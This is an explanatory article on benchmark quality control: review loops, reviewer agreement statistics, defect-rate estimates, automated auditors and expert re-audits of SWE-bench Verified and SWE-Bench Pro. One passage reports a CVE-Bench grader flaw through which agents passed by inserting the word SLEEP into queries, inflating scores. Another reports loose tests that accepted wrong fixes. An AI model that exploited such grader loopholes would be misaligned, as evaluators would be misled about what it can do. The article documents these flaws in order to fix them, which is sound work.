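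The researchers accepted an item only if all four versions passed review. Their main measure is how often a model that answers correctly without a hint gives a wrong answer after a misleading one. If the misleading hint also changes the task, a wrong answer doesn't show that the hint misled the model. They therefore revised or rejected items if, for example, the added context changed the task or the irrelevant text contained a clue.

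Removing only the faulty version would keep more material, but the four conditions would then contain different questions, so a difference in scores could come from one set being harder.

The rule can be expensive. If each version has a 5% chance of a fault, independently of the others, the probability that all four pass is

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

About 19% of the items would then need revision or rejection. The actual figure may be lower because the four versions share a question and a reference answer, so a fault in either affects all of them.

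A second annotator checked every item written by the first. If they disagreed or had little confidence, an adjudicator approved the item, asked for a revision or rejected it.

### The risk in repeated revision

Every round of revision gives a faulty item another chance to pass. Suppose that a writer tries to repair a fault but never succeeds, and that reviewers miss it 20% of the time in each round. If the rounds are independent, the probability that the item passes within three rounds is

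1 − 0.8³ = 0.488

Nearly half of such items would be accepted, even though each review catches 80% of them. If three reviewers all had to approve the same version, the probability of acceptance would be only 0.2³, or 0.8%. The loop accepts far more of them because it ends at the first approval, so one reviewer's mistake is enough to let an item through.

The 49% figure holds only if the reviews are independent. If some faults are obvious to every reviewer and others to none, further rounds change nothing and 20% of the items pass. The true figure is probably in between. A reviewer who remembers the fault will look for it, which lowers the risk further, but they may pay less attention to the rest of the item.

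The psychiatric scenarios went through such a loop, with each revised scenario returning to the same reviewer. Of 128 candidates, 89 passed in the first round, 27 in the second and 11 in the third, and one was rejected. Yuan and colleagues also approved their last 12 tasks in the third round. Most of these late approvals may well be sound, but there are so few that an extra check would take little work.

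The most useful safeguard is a second review by someone who did not do the first. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), a benchmark of clinical dilemmas, one physician could approve, edit or reject each case. A second physician then reviewed the remaining cases without seeing the first one's edits or decisions, and made the final decision on including each one. Of 110 cases, 60 were rejected. For the Agent Planning Benchmark, another author likewise checked each corrected task.

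However, a reviewer who doesn't know the item's history may overlook a fault that someone else found. It would be better for the reviewer to record a verdict first, then check for each fault found in earlier rounds. If two independent reviewers had to approve every version, and each missed the fault 20% of the time, the probability of both missing it would be 4% in each round and about 12% for at least one of three rounds.

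The builders should also rerun all the checks, including those the item passed before. Repeating only the clarity check would miss a shortcut added by the repair, such as a date that leads a model straight to Report 19.

Capping the number of rounds limits how many chances a faulty item has to pass. If the check misses a fault 20% of the time, a faulty item has a 36% chance of passing within two rounds and a 67% chance within five. SaaS-Bench caps the rounds in its drafting loop. An item that still fails after two or three attempts probably has a problem with its basic idea, and replacing it may be faster than revising it again.

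Finally, builders need to log the reason for each decision. STAGE records each correction with the action taken, the reason and the supporting scenes, and keeps the old version available. *RINI* (2026), in which models generate proposals from prepared evidence, uses fixed reasons such as "no decisive evidence" and "cutoff violation". Fixed reasons are easy to count, so a builder can see whether a fault keeps recurring and correct the generator. Builders can learn little from rejections that lack a clear reason, and the exam-question study needed a separate category for items rejected without comments or for unclear reasons.

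The log entry for the pump question with two failures could read: "Version 1 failed on clarity because Pump 4 also failed in June (Reports 16 and 21). I added 'Pump 2' to the question. A new solver should try version 2." The next reviewer then knows what changed and can check whether the change worked.

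## How can the quality of the released set be estimated and reported?

A log of review decisions records why each item was accepted into a dataset, but not how often those decisions were wrong. Builders can estimate this by having people audit a random sample of the accepted items. They usually publish how many of the sampled items were flawed and how often the reviewers agreed. Users mostly need the number of flawed items, and the agreement rate helps them judge how far to trust that number.

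### Agreement between reviewers

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two reviewers give the same verdict. Its weakness is that two careless reviewers who pass almost everything will agree almost all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if each reviewer passed the same number of items but picked them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

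When nearly every item passes, kappa can be low even though the reviewers rarely disagree. Suppose that two reviewers check 100 items. Both pass 96, and each fails two that the other passes. Each reviewer therefore passes 98 items, and

p_e = 0.98² + 0.02² = 0.9608

κ = (0.96 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) ≈ −0.02

Raw agreement is 96%, but kappa is slightly below zero, the value expected by chance. A few verdicts can also change kappa a lot. If each reviewer had also failed one of the two items the other failed, kappa would be 0.66. The table compares these two cases on four measures.

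| Measure | No failures in common | Two failures in common |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 96% | 98% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.02 | 0.66 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Agreement on failures | 0% | 67% |

Gwet's AC1 is a simpler version of the AC2 statistic that Park and colleagues used. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement as p_e = 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of items passed, averaged across the two reviewers. Agreement on failures is twice the number of items that both reviewers failed, divided by the total number of failures they recorded.

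AC1 is more stable than kappa, but it is barely affected by whether the reviewers found the same faults, which matters in an audit. The low kappa in the first case correctly reflects that they found none in common. It is best to publish the four counts behind these measures (both pass, both fail, and each reviewer failing alone) so that readers can calculate any of the measures.

The counts also give a rough idea of how many faults both reviewers missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many they catch both times. A version of their formula for small numbers is

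N = (a + 1)(b + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

where a and b are the numbers of items that each reviewer failed, m is the number that both failed, and N is the estimated number of flawed items. Both cases have four failed items in total. With no failures in common, N is 8, which suggests that the reviewers missed as many flawed items as they found. With two in common, N is 4.3, so they probably missed few or none. The formula assumes that every failed item is really flawed and that the reviewers notice faults independently. If they tend to overlook the same faults, the estimate will be too low.

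In the audit of MisleadQA, two reviewers checked each of 150 items and disagreed on one. Raw agreement was 99.3%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about zero. Wang and colleagues reported only raw agreement because chance-corrected measures are unstable when nearly every answer is "yes".

Audits with three reviewers can report the average agreement between pairs of reviewers. *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure for DelegSearchBench, a benchmark that tests whether models know when to search for missing information. An item scores 1 if all three reviewers agree and 1/3 if they split two to one, because then only one of the three pairs agrees. Over 100 items, the average agreement on whether an item was usable was 0.92.

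Judging from the published figures, all three reviewers agreed on 88 items and split on 12. All three rejected four of the six items that the majority judged unusable. A version of kappa for three reviewers would be about 0.49, so they agreed on the faults considerably more than they would by chance, though far from perfectly.

### What a random sample can establish

The share of flawed items in a sample estimates the *residual defect rate*, the share of all accepted items that are still flawed. In MisleadQA's audit, one of 150 items was flawed, which gives an estimate of 0.67%. The 95% interval extends up to about 3.7%, because at any higher true rate, the chance of finding at most one flawed item in the sample would be below 2.5%. Up to about 35 of the 959 items in the main set could therefore be flawed.

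These figures are calculated as if the 150 items were a simple random sample, but Wang and colleagues sampled some question types more heavily than others. They took 50 of the 192 questions about things that share a name and only 30 of the 400 about minimum wages. The flawed item was in the first group. Weighting each group by its size lowers the estimate from 0.67% to 0.4%, or from about six flawed items in the main set to about four. The uneven sampling also makes the upper limit approximate.

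Small audits leave much more uncertainty. For APEX-Accounting, independent experts solved 20 finished tasks, and one needed revision. This gives an estimated flaw rate of 5%, but the interval extends to about 25%. However, solving a task again is more thorough than reading it, so a small audit that does this may find faults that a larger audit based on reading would miss.

A sample without any flawed items doesn't prove that the dataset has none. If the defect rate is r, the probability that n randomly chosen items are all sound is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound:

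(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

If reviewers check a random sample of items and find no defects, they can say with 95% confidence that the defect rate of the whole set is below about 15% for a sample of 20, below 2% for 150 and below 1% for 300. Many agent benchmarks have fewer than 300 items, so builders who want to claim a rate below 1% would do better to check every item.

The calculation also assumes a single audit. Suppose that 10% of a dataset is flawed and its builders will release it once a sample of 20 contains no flawed items. The first sample has a 12% chance of passing. If they draw five samples without improving the dataset, the chance that at least one passes is 48%. Builders should therefore fix the sample size in advance and report every audit, including those that failed. Wang and colleagues fixed their sample before the reviewers started.

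### Defects that the reviewers could not see

An audit's upper bound applies only to defects that its reviewers could find. MisleadQA's reviewers had to take the source facts as correct and could not consult outside material. They checked whether each of the three passages supported the intended answer and differed from the others only as planned. If the source database had listed the wrong minimum wage for Nebraska, an item based on it would still have passed. The reviewers also did not fully check the wrong answer options, so the 3.7% upper bound does not cover every way an item could have two correct answers.

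Reviewers can also miss faults that they were asked to look for. In the one flawed item, the question was about Jamie Elliott and two of the passages were about James Harry Elliott, who might not be the same person. One reviewer noticed this, the other passed the item, and a third confirmed the fault. If reviewers find only a share s of the flawed items and raise no false alarms, then

true defect rate = observed defect rate / s

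If the reviewers as a group caught only half of the flawed items, the upper limit would be about 7.4% instead of 3.7%. One way to estimate the share they catch, s, is to add items with known flaws to the sample and count how many the reviewers find.

The choice of reviewer can also change the result. *Dual Optimal* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced PersonaKnob, a dataset for training models to be honest and empathetic without flattering users. Each instance pairs a good response with worse ones that should each fail on exactly one trait. A graduate student and a language model not used to build the dataset separately audited a sample of accepted instances.

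| Fault | Rate found by the model | Rate found by the student |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario is unrealistic or contradicts itself | 5.6% | 2.4% |
| The good response distorts the scenario | 7.4% | 3.5% |
| A worse response is a poor contrast | 8.8% | 4.9% |

The researchers trust the student's rates more. The model's rates were higher on all nine detailed criteria, which they take as a sign that the model was oversensitive. But the same pattern would appear if the student had overlooked faults that the model found. A second person could settle this by reviewing the instances on which the two disagreed. The models that screened MisleadQA flagged both sound and faulty items, so the true rates for PersonaKnob may well lie between the two columns.

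The appendix that reports these rates also does not give the sample size, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval. It calls the sample random, but the main text refers to "curated samples", which would not support an estimate for the whole dataset.

Adding the student's three rates gives 10.8%, which the researchers use as an upper bound on the share of instances with any fault. The sum equals that share only if no instance has more than one kind of fault. In the audit of DelegSearchBench, the failure rates on the four criteria add up to 16%, but only six of the 100 items were unusable, and these failed between two and three criteria each on average. Reporting the share of items with at least one fault avoids this double counting.

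### False acceptances and false rejections

A quality-control process can accept a flawed item (a *false acceptance*) or reject a sound one (a *false rejection*). Auditing accepted items measures only false acceptances.

Yao and colleagues' pipeline accepted items automatically, and three graduate students fluent in Chinese and English then reviewed 100 of them. The students had practiced on 20 other items and agreed on written criteria. For each item, they saw the question, the answer and the documents, but not the pipeline's explanations of why each document was relevant or misleading.

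The majority judged 94 of the 100 items usable, which gives an estimated defect rate of 6%, with an exact 95% interval of 2.2% to 12.6%. Nobody reviewed the rejected candidates, so the pipeline could have discarded many good questions without affecting this result.

False rejections don't make a score wrong, but they waste work and can remove whole types of question. Suppose a process accepts 400 of 1,000 candidates, and 5% of the accepted items are flawed while 30% of the rejected ones are sound. The dataset has 380 sound items, but the process has discarded another 180, nearly a third of the sound candidates. Reviewing a small random sample of the rejected items would reveal the problem. If most of the sound items in the sample had failed the same check, the builders could correct that check and restore the items it had wrongly rejected.

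The rate also depends on what the builders do with the flawed items they find. Yao and colleagues removed theirs, so the 6% describes the dataset before the audit. They note that measuring the released set would require a new sample. If the original pool had 429 items, the 329 unaudited items would contain about 20 flawed ones, or roughly 4.7% of the 423 left after the six removals. But the paper also gives 429 as the size of the final set, so it is unclear whether that number includes the removed items.

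Wang and colleagues instead left the flawed MisleadQA item in the release. This keeps the audit result and the published scores valid for the same set of items, but every future user will be testing models on an item known to be faulty. Removing the item in a new version and recalculating the scores from the saved responses would be better.

### What developers disclose

Many benchmark papers have not reported even basic information about uncertainty. In *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy et al., 2024), at least two reviewers scored each of 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria, using only material that the developers had published. Fourteen had neither repeated runs of the same model nor any measure of statistical significance or uncertainty. Seventeen had no easy-to-run script for reproducing the original results, and another four had a script for only some of them. These 2024 figures may not describe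 current practice.

Repeated runs show how much a score varies by chance, but they don't reveal flawed items, because a wrong reference answer stays the same in every run. A paper therefore needs to report flawed items separately.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers three things: whether a task requires the intended ability, whether the grader recognizes success, and what the developers report. Under the checklist, developers who can't avoid a flaw should describe what they did to limit it and give evidence of its effect, including numbers. When a full check is too expensive, the checklist recommends estimating the effect from a sample.

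Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had faults in their tasks, and seven had faults in their grading. All ten had gaps in their reporting, and eight were published without acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design or implementation.

Reporting the effect on scores matters because a single grader fault can affect many items. CVE-Bench, for example, tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in web applications. In one type of attack, the agent makes a database pause and learns about its contents from the delay. The grader looked for the command SLEEP in the database's log, where it could appear even if the database never ran it. Agents could therefore pass by adding the word anywhere in a query, which inflated measured performance by 32.5%. Zhu and colleagues found and fixed this fault while revising the benchmark.

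If a share d of the items is flawed, correcting them can change one model's score by at most d. It can change the gap between two models by up to 2d, since one model may gain points while the other loses them. With a defect rate of 3.7%, a lead of up to 7.4 percentage points could disappear in the worst case. The actual change is usually smaller because most models pass or fail the same flawed items. Developers can measure this change on the audited sample by scoring each model with and without the flawed items.

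Official guidance published in 2026 is mostly for people who run evaluations rather than those who write the items. In January, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a draft on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analyzing and reporting the results (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). In a separate publication, AI 800-3, NIST used the results of 22 models on three benchmarks to demonstrate a statistical method that often measures the uncertainty of scores more precisely. This precision helps when comparing models, but it doesn't correct for wrong reference answers.

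In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* for independent evaluators. The guidance recommends inspecting test items by hand where possible and comparing automatic grades with human judgements on a representative sample. It explicitly does not cover how to build an evaluation.

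A later NIST draft, AI 200-2, is closer to the builders' task. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (ANSI, 2026) describes its four-stage method for organizations that want to develop their own assessments. NIST (2026) released the draft for comment in August, so for now builders will probably get more specific help with reporting from research checklists.

### Figures to publish

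A dataset paper should give at least these figures:

- the number of candidates, and how many the builders accepted unchanged, revised, rejected or held
- the size of the audit sample, how the builders drew it, and from which version of the dataset
- the number of sampled items with at least one defect, with a 95% interval
- the number of items that both reviewers passed, that both failed, and that each failed alone
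- the criteria the reviewers checked, and anything they had to take as correct
- the number of sound items in a random sample of the rejected candidates
- the number of flawed items removed after the audit, and each model's score on the sample with and without them

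## How well do automated auditors find defective items?

People who audit a dataset by hand can usually check only a sample. An automated auditor can check every item, and builders can run it before or after release. Each finding consists of an item and a suspected defect, and a person then has to decide whether the defect is real.

Automated auditors take two main approaches. In a *cross-check*, a language model compares the parts of an item, such as the question, reference answer and grader, with one another. In a *response analysis*, a script searches many models' answers for odd patterns, such as an item that weak models get right and strong models get wrong. Cross-checks resemble the model screens that builders run on candidate items, but cover the finished item, including its code.

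Two numbers describe how well an auditor works:

precision = findings that are real defects / all findings

recall = real defects found / all real defects

Neither precision nor recall is very informative alone. An auditor that flags every item, for example, has perfect recall. Recall is also hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of a dataset's defects. Planting known defects helps, but even that list can be incomplete. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a test in which models looked for rule violations planted in records of a financial agent's actions. One planted change caused a second violation that wasn't on the list, and models that reported it initially lost points for a correct finding.

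### BenchGuard's six phases

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced BenchGuard, a cross-checking tool for agent benchmarks, in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* They tested it on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks. A script grades each task by comparing the agent's output with that of a reference solution. One task's instructions were to analyze "ecg_1000hz.csv", but its reference solution read "bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv".

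BenchGuard gives a model the instruction, reference solution, grader and environment, and asks it to work through six phases:

1. *Understand the task.* The model notes the required output and calculation. Here it would also note that the input is "ecg_1000hz.csv".
2. *Check the reference solution.* It follows the code line by line and finds the line that reads the other file.
3. *Check the grader.* It asks whether the script measures what the instruction requests and accepts every valid format. An agent that used the named file would be graded against results from different data.
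4. *Check the instruction.* It looks for contradictions and missing information. It ignores details that an agent could discover, such as column names, and reports choices that an agent could not, such as a statistical threshold.
5. *Check the environment.* It looks for missing software and wrong file paths.
6. *Consolidate.* It merges findings that a single fix would resolve and separates those that need different fixes. The file mismatch comes up in several phases, but correcting the name in the instruction resolves it, so the model reports it once.

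Each finding cites the relevant lines and includes a severity and a confidence score. With those lines, a reviewer can confirm the mismatch between the instruction and the code in seconds, although neither looks wrong by itself.

BenchGuard found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's developers confirmed. Several rounds of human review, including review by nine experts, had missed all 12. Claude Opus 4.6 found 10 of them on its own, and each of the other four models found seven. These results show that BenchGuard can find real defects, but not how many it misses, because the list of 12 came from the audit itself.

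A better test of recall used 50 tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. Independent experts had already revised 17 of them, and Tu and colleagues divided the revisions into 24 issues. The table shows how many of these issues the five models matched exactly.

| Which findings count | Expert issues matched | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Those of the best single model | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Those from at least one of five models | 20 of 24 | 83.3% |
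| Those from at least two models | 15 of 24 | 62.5% |
| Those from at least three models | 11 of 24 | 45.8% |

The whole audit cost $14.38, or about 29 cents per task for all five models. It reached 83.3% recall with 383 findings, including duplicates, but 272 of these did not even partially match an expert issue. Tu and colleagues sorted the unmatched findings in under an hour. Many were general complaints about the grader or objections to defensible scientific choices. Only 24, concerning five tasks, described a clear contradiction that would change the answer.

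Some of these contradictions were probably real defects that the experts had overlooked. In one task, the reference solution dropped two samples that the instruction did not mention. All five models flagged this, but the experts had left the task unchanged in their revision.

The recall figure also depends on what counts as the same issue. A model decided which findings matched, and the researchers found no mistakes when they checked the exact matches by hand. Two other models making the same decisions counted 19 and 17 matches instead of 20. One of the missed issues was an ambiguous "frequency ratio" that no model found. This suggests that cross-checks are weaker when a defect depends on the conventions of a field.

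### A test against the maintainers' own fixes

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi et al., 2026) describes Auto Benchmark Audit, which uses two agents. The first collects an item's files and records their locations. The second opens the files and judges the instruction, environment and grader. In *static mode* the second agent sees only the item, while in *trajectory mode* it also reads records of agents' attempts.

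The auditor imagines giving the instruction to five competent developers who cannot see the tests. If most would write something that fails the tests, the task has an issue, unless it is clear but very hard. An issue is *minor* if a developer could close the gap with some work, and *major* if expertise can't close it.

The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, had proposed fixes without seeing the audit. Wang and colleagues extracted 21 issues from those fixes and ran the auditor in trajectory mode. It found 14 of the 21 (66.7% recall) under strict matching, which requires the same root cause, and 17 (81.0%) when partial matches were included.

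One of the 14 was in a task about running Windows 3.11 in an emulator. The instruction asked for a way to send keystrokes from outside, and the emulator offers several. The test accepted only one, at a file path that the instruction didn't give. The auditor missed a task in which the grader failed any agent that changed the database, although the instruction didn't forbid changes.

Of 24 findings, 14 matched a fix by the maintainers, giving a strict precision of 58.3%. This is a lower bound, since an unmatched finding could be a real defect that the maintainers had not fixed. The auditor also flagged 11 tasks that the maintainers had left unchanged. The researchers reviewed the seven of these with major issues and confirmed 8 of the 11 findings in them. Across both groups, at least 22 of 35 findings (63%) were correct.

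Auto Benchmark Audit did slightly better than BenchGuard on the 50 BIXBench tasks when both used Claude Opus 4.6. It found 15 of the 24 issues, while BenchGuard found 13, and its strict precision was 50.0%, compared with 38.7% for BenchGuard. The difference of two issues is too small to show that one tool is generally better.

### Why a flag rate is not a defect rate

Wang and colleagues then ran the auditor in static mode on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, at roughly 60 cents per task. It flagged major issues in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%.

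| Field | Tasks audited | Tasks with a major flag |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 3,900 | 42.2% |
| Medicine | 4,014 | 41.5% |
| Professional work | 1,160 | 38.4% |
| Coding | 5,041 | 14.1% |
| Mathematics | 3,060 | 13.2% |
| All nine fields | 34,285 | 25.7% |

It would be wrong to conclude that a quarter of all benchmark tasks are broken. As in a human audit, dividing the share of flagged tasks, f, by recall, s, allows for missed defects. An automated auditor also raises many false alarms, and multiplying by precision, p, removes those. With both measured per task, the true defect rate is

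d = f × p / s

When the researchers checked 56 major flags by hand, strict precision was 73%. If the auditor had missed nothing, about 19% of the tasks would have a major defect. With the 66.7% recall from Terminal-Bench 2, the estimate would be

0.257 × 0.73 / 0.667 ≈ 28%

These estimates are only illustrative. The recall was measured in a different mode, with an earlier model and on a single benchmark. The precision has a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 84%, and the 56 flags came from 12 prominent benchmarks that may not resemble the other 156.

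None of those 12 was a safety benchmark, so the 42.2% for safety and alignment is the least certain figure in the table. The flags are also spread very unevenly across benchmarks. The auditor flagged 6 of 200 tasks in SAGE-Eval, but 197 of 200 in BenchmarkCards and 115 of 116 in PrefCleanBench. When nearly every task in a benchmark is flagged, the likely cause is something the tasks share, such as a faulty grader or a mistake by the agent that collected the files. Excluding the four safety benchmarks with more than 85% of their tasks flagged lowers the safety and alignment rate to about a third.

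A flag can also sound convincing and still fail review. In one office task, an agent had to enter official web sources for a list of AI models. The auditor objected that the only accepted source for one model was a private user's copy of the code, but the human reviewer did not consider this a defect. Reviewers did confirm a flag on a question about Fra Angelico's *Annunciation*. The answer key said the painting was made for a royal palace, but it was painted for a convent in Florence.

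Running the code can settle many disputes of this kind. In *Veritas* (2026), a second model tries to refute each finding that the auditor draws from a grader's source code. A task counts as defective only if running the grader then confirms at least one finding. By this standard, 27 of 82 tasks in the Agents' Last Exam benchmark were defective. One grader was supposed to penalize wrongly identified genes but counted only the correct ones, so an agent could list extra genes without losing points. The number of confirmed defects is still only a minimum, because running the code can't confirm a defect that nobody suspected.

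Automated auditors can also flag too few items. Auto Benchmark Audit flagged 227 of the 731 public tasks in the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, including those with only minor issues. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731. Some of those repairs may have improved tasks that were already usable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the auditor missed many defects.

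### Odd patterns in many models' answers

A response analysis doesn't need to understand the item. It starts from a table of which models answered which items correctly. The usual measure is the *item-total correlation*, which is the discrimination index that Jiang and colleagues used on MMLU, except that the total includes the item itself. Suppose that five models answer two questions about the pump collection, one of which has a wrong reference answer. A 1 means that the model's answer matched the reference answer:

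| Model | Score on the other items | Item with a right reference answer | Item with a wrong reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 0 |
| B | 80% | 1 | 0 |
| C | 60% | 1 | 0 |
| D | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| E | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation | | 0.90 | −0.44 |

Model D made a mistake that happened to match the wrong reference answer, so the correlation is negative.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, show that scores on each question should correlate positively with total scores if a single ability explains the models' scores. They chose questions for review using a related measure that compares each question with every other question instead of with the total. Experts then reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks.

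The study's headline precision of 84% comes from its best benchmark, where 42 of the 50 flagged items were flawed. Precision was lower on the other benchmarks. The flaws also include faults in the grading software, which marked "$7.00" wrong on one question because it expected "$7".

Recall can be low even when precision among the top 50 is high. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, earlier annotators had found 88 flawed questions among 997, so reviewing 50 questions could have found at most 57% of them. Truong and colleagues tried several measures on GSM8K and found that each missed some flawed questions. But the expert also found 16 flawed questions that the earlier annotators had missed.

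Land and Bikel (2026) used a more elaborate method in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. For each item, they fitted two curves to the answers of 114 models. One curve assumes that an extremely strong model would match the reference answer, the other that it never would. The indicator is the difference in how well they fit:

Δℓ = ℓ(never) − ℓ(always)

where ℓ is the average log-likelihood, which is higher for a better fit. A positive value means that models increasingly reject the reference answer as they get stronger. Of the 200 items with the highest values, 95% had a wrong reference answer. However, GPT-5.4 made that judgement from several strong models' opinions, so the figure partly measures agreement between models.

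Response analysis can't assess an item that every model passes or every model fails, because the correlation is then undefined. Land and Bikel had to exclude 1,685 of 20,986 items because all the generative models chose the same answer. The models got most of these right, but the rest deserve a separate review because items that every model fails are especially likely to be flawed. A sound item can also have a low correlation if it tests a different skill from the rest of the benchmark.

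### Before release

Both studies used model answers from published benchmarks. An unreleased dataset has no leaderboard answers to reuse, so its builders have to pay for every attempt. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations, which may be affordable for multiple-choice questions but would be very expensive for agent tasks that take hours.

With only a few models, the correlations are mostly chance. Suppose 1,000 sound items all have a true correlation of 0.3. A standard approximation predicts that about six would show a negative correlation if measured across 70 independent models, and about 330 if measured across five. The −0.44 in the table above is therefore weak evidence on its own.

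Running the same five models many times does not solve the problem, because repeated sampling gives better estimates for those models but adds no information about others (*Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, 2026). *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) presents a method designed for tests with many items and few respondents, and suggests pilot studies as a natural use. But even the small school pilot in its data had 106 responses per item.

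Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, tried to find defective multiple-choice questions using only three small models and the probabilities they assign to each answer option. They replaced the wrong options with the names of unrelated cities, which should make the right answer obvious, and flagged a question if the models still failed.

In a test on 373 MMLU questions, nine of which experts had labelled as flawed, the method flagged only two. Both were flawed, so precision was 1.0 but recall was 0.22. Adding a language model that judged the wording raised recall to 0.44 (four of the nine), but seven of the 11 flagged questions were then false alarms. With only nine flawed questions in the test, the true value behind the 0.22 recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.60.

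The method also raises false alarms. Across four benchmarks, the city names themselves caused 21 of 30 flags. For example, "Paris" is a correct answer to "Which of these is *not* a mammal?"

Pilot runs are more useful if a person or model reviews them. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a model first compared each task's instruction, tests and reference solution, and flagged 161 tasks. The builders then ran four combinations of agent software and model on every task, and another model judged whether the agent or the task caused each failure. This second check flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the first check had missed.

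Pilot runs can also improve the cross-check. When BenchGuard received an agent's program for each ScienceAgentBench task, GPT-5.4 found 10 of the 12 confirmed defects, compared with 7 without the programs. On BIXBench, where it received only summaries of the agents' work, the results were mixed, and Claude Opus 4.6 found fewer issues than it did without them. This is a reason for builders to keep the full record of each pilot run.

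Reviewers should read a sample of passing attempts as well as failed ones, because failed attempts don't reveal a grader that is too loose. Zhang and colleagues examined 1,854 different fixes that had passed the hidden tests for a set of SWE-Gym tasks, and judged 26.1% of them wrong. At least one wrong fix had passed in 224 of the 432 tasks that had any passing fix. These errors were common on easy and hard tasks alike, so the sample should include passing attempts at every level of difficulty.

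## How many accepted items turn out to be flawed?

Automated audits are recent, and the best evidence of how many flawed items remain still comes from experts who rechecked well-known benchmarks after release. Their results imply that about 6% of the items in MMLU, at least 16% in SWE-bench Verified and about 30% in SWE-Bench Pro were flawed. These figures are based on human judgments, unlike the 25.7% of tasks that Auto Benchmark Audit flagged. However, each figure depends on which items the experts examined and what they counted as a flaw.

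### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, from 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives a description of a problem and must change the code so that it passes hidden tests, most of which come from the original fix. Some descriptions were too vague, and some tests rejected good fixes. In 2024, OpenAI therefore had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

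OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports serious flaws in 82 (59.4%) of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The best score on the benchmark had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI audited these tasks to find out whether the slowdown came from the models or the tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported.

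In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required one particular implementation. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked functionality that nobody had requested. For example, one original change fixed three bugs, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

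It would be wrong to apply the 59.4% to all 500 tasks, because tasks that a strong model fails are more likely to be flawed. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the share for the whole set would be

82 / 500 = 16.4%

This is a minimum, since nobody audited those 362. The true share is probably higher, because o3 would consistently pass tasks whose tests are too loose, and the audit left out tasks that o3 consistently passed.

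Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, checked all 500 tasks for overly strict tests. They had two models read each description and its tests, and flagged a task if both models thought that a reasonable correct fix could fail. This flagged 117 tasks, or 23.4%. On tasks with known verdicts, the pair had flagged 89.3% of the overly strict ones and 4.3% of the sound ones. Correcting for both rates hardly changes the estimate:

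(0.234 − 0.043) / (0.893 − 0.043) ≈ 0.22

At least 90% of the top agents had solved each of the sound tasks in that trial, so false alarms may be more common on hard tasks. The estimate also leaves out loose tests. Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-ABS, a project that wrote stronger tests for the same benchmark. These tests rejected about 20% of the top agents' fixes that the original tests had accepted.

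### SWE-Bench Pro

In the same February announcement, OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks that usually take longer. The next day, a blog post, *swe bench pro is even worse*, advised against it after an audit of 100 random tasks. The most common problem was loose tests. For example, one task requires letting users register with an invitation but no email address, yet both of its tests supply an email address.

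OpenAI then did its own audit, which it describes in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews of those 286 followed:

- Agents with access to each task's code ran the tests and checked whether nearby code settled any ambiguity. After several independent repeats, a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review counted 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731.
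- Five trained software engineers reviewed each task and formed a judgement before they saw the filter's analysis. They passed disagreements on for further review. They counted 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI summarized the two counts as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

The engineers were more likely than the agents to call a task broken, and more likely to find several faults in the same task. The largest difference concerned loose tests, which the engineers named as the main issue in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%, possibly because an agent can expose a strict test by running a correct fix that fails, whereas noticing a loose test requires thinking of a wrong fix that would pass. Both counts may be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

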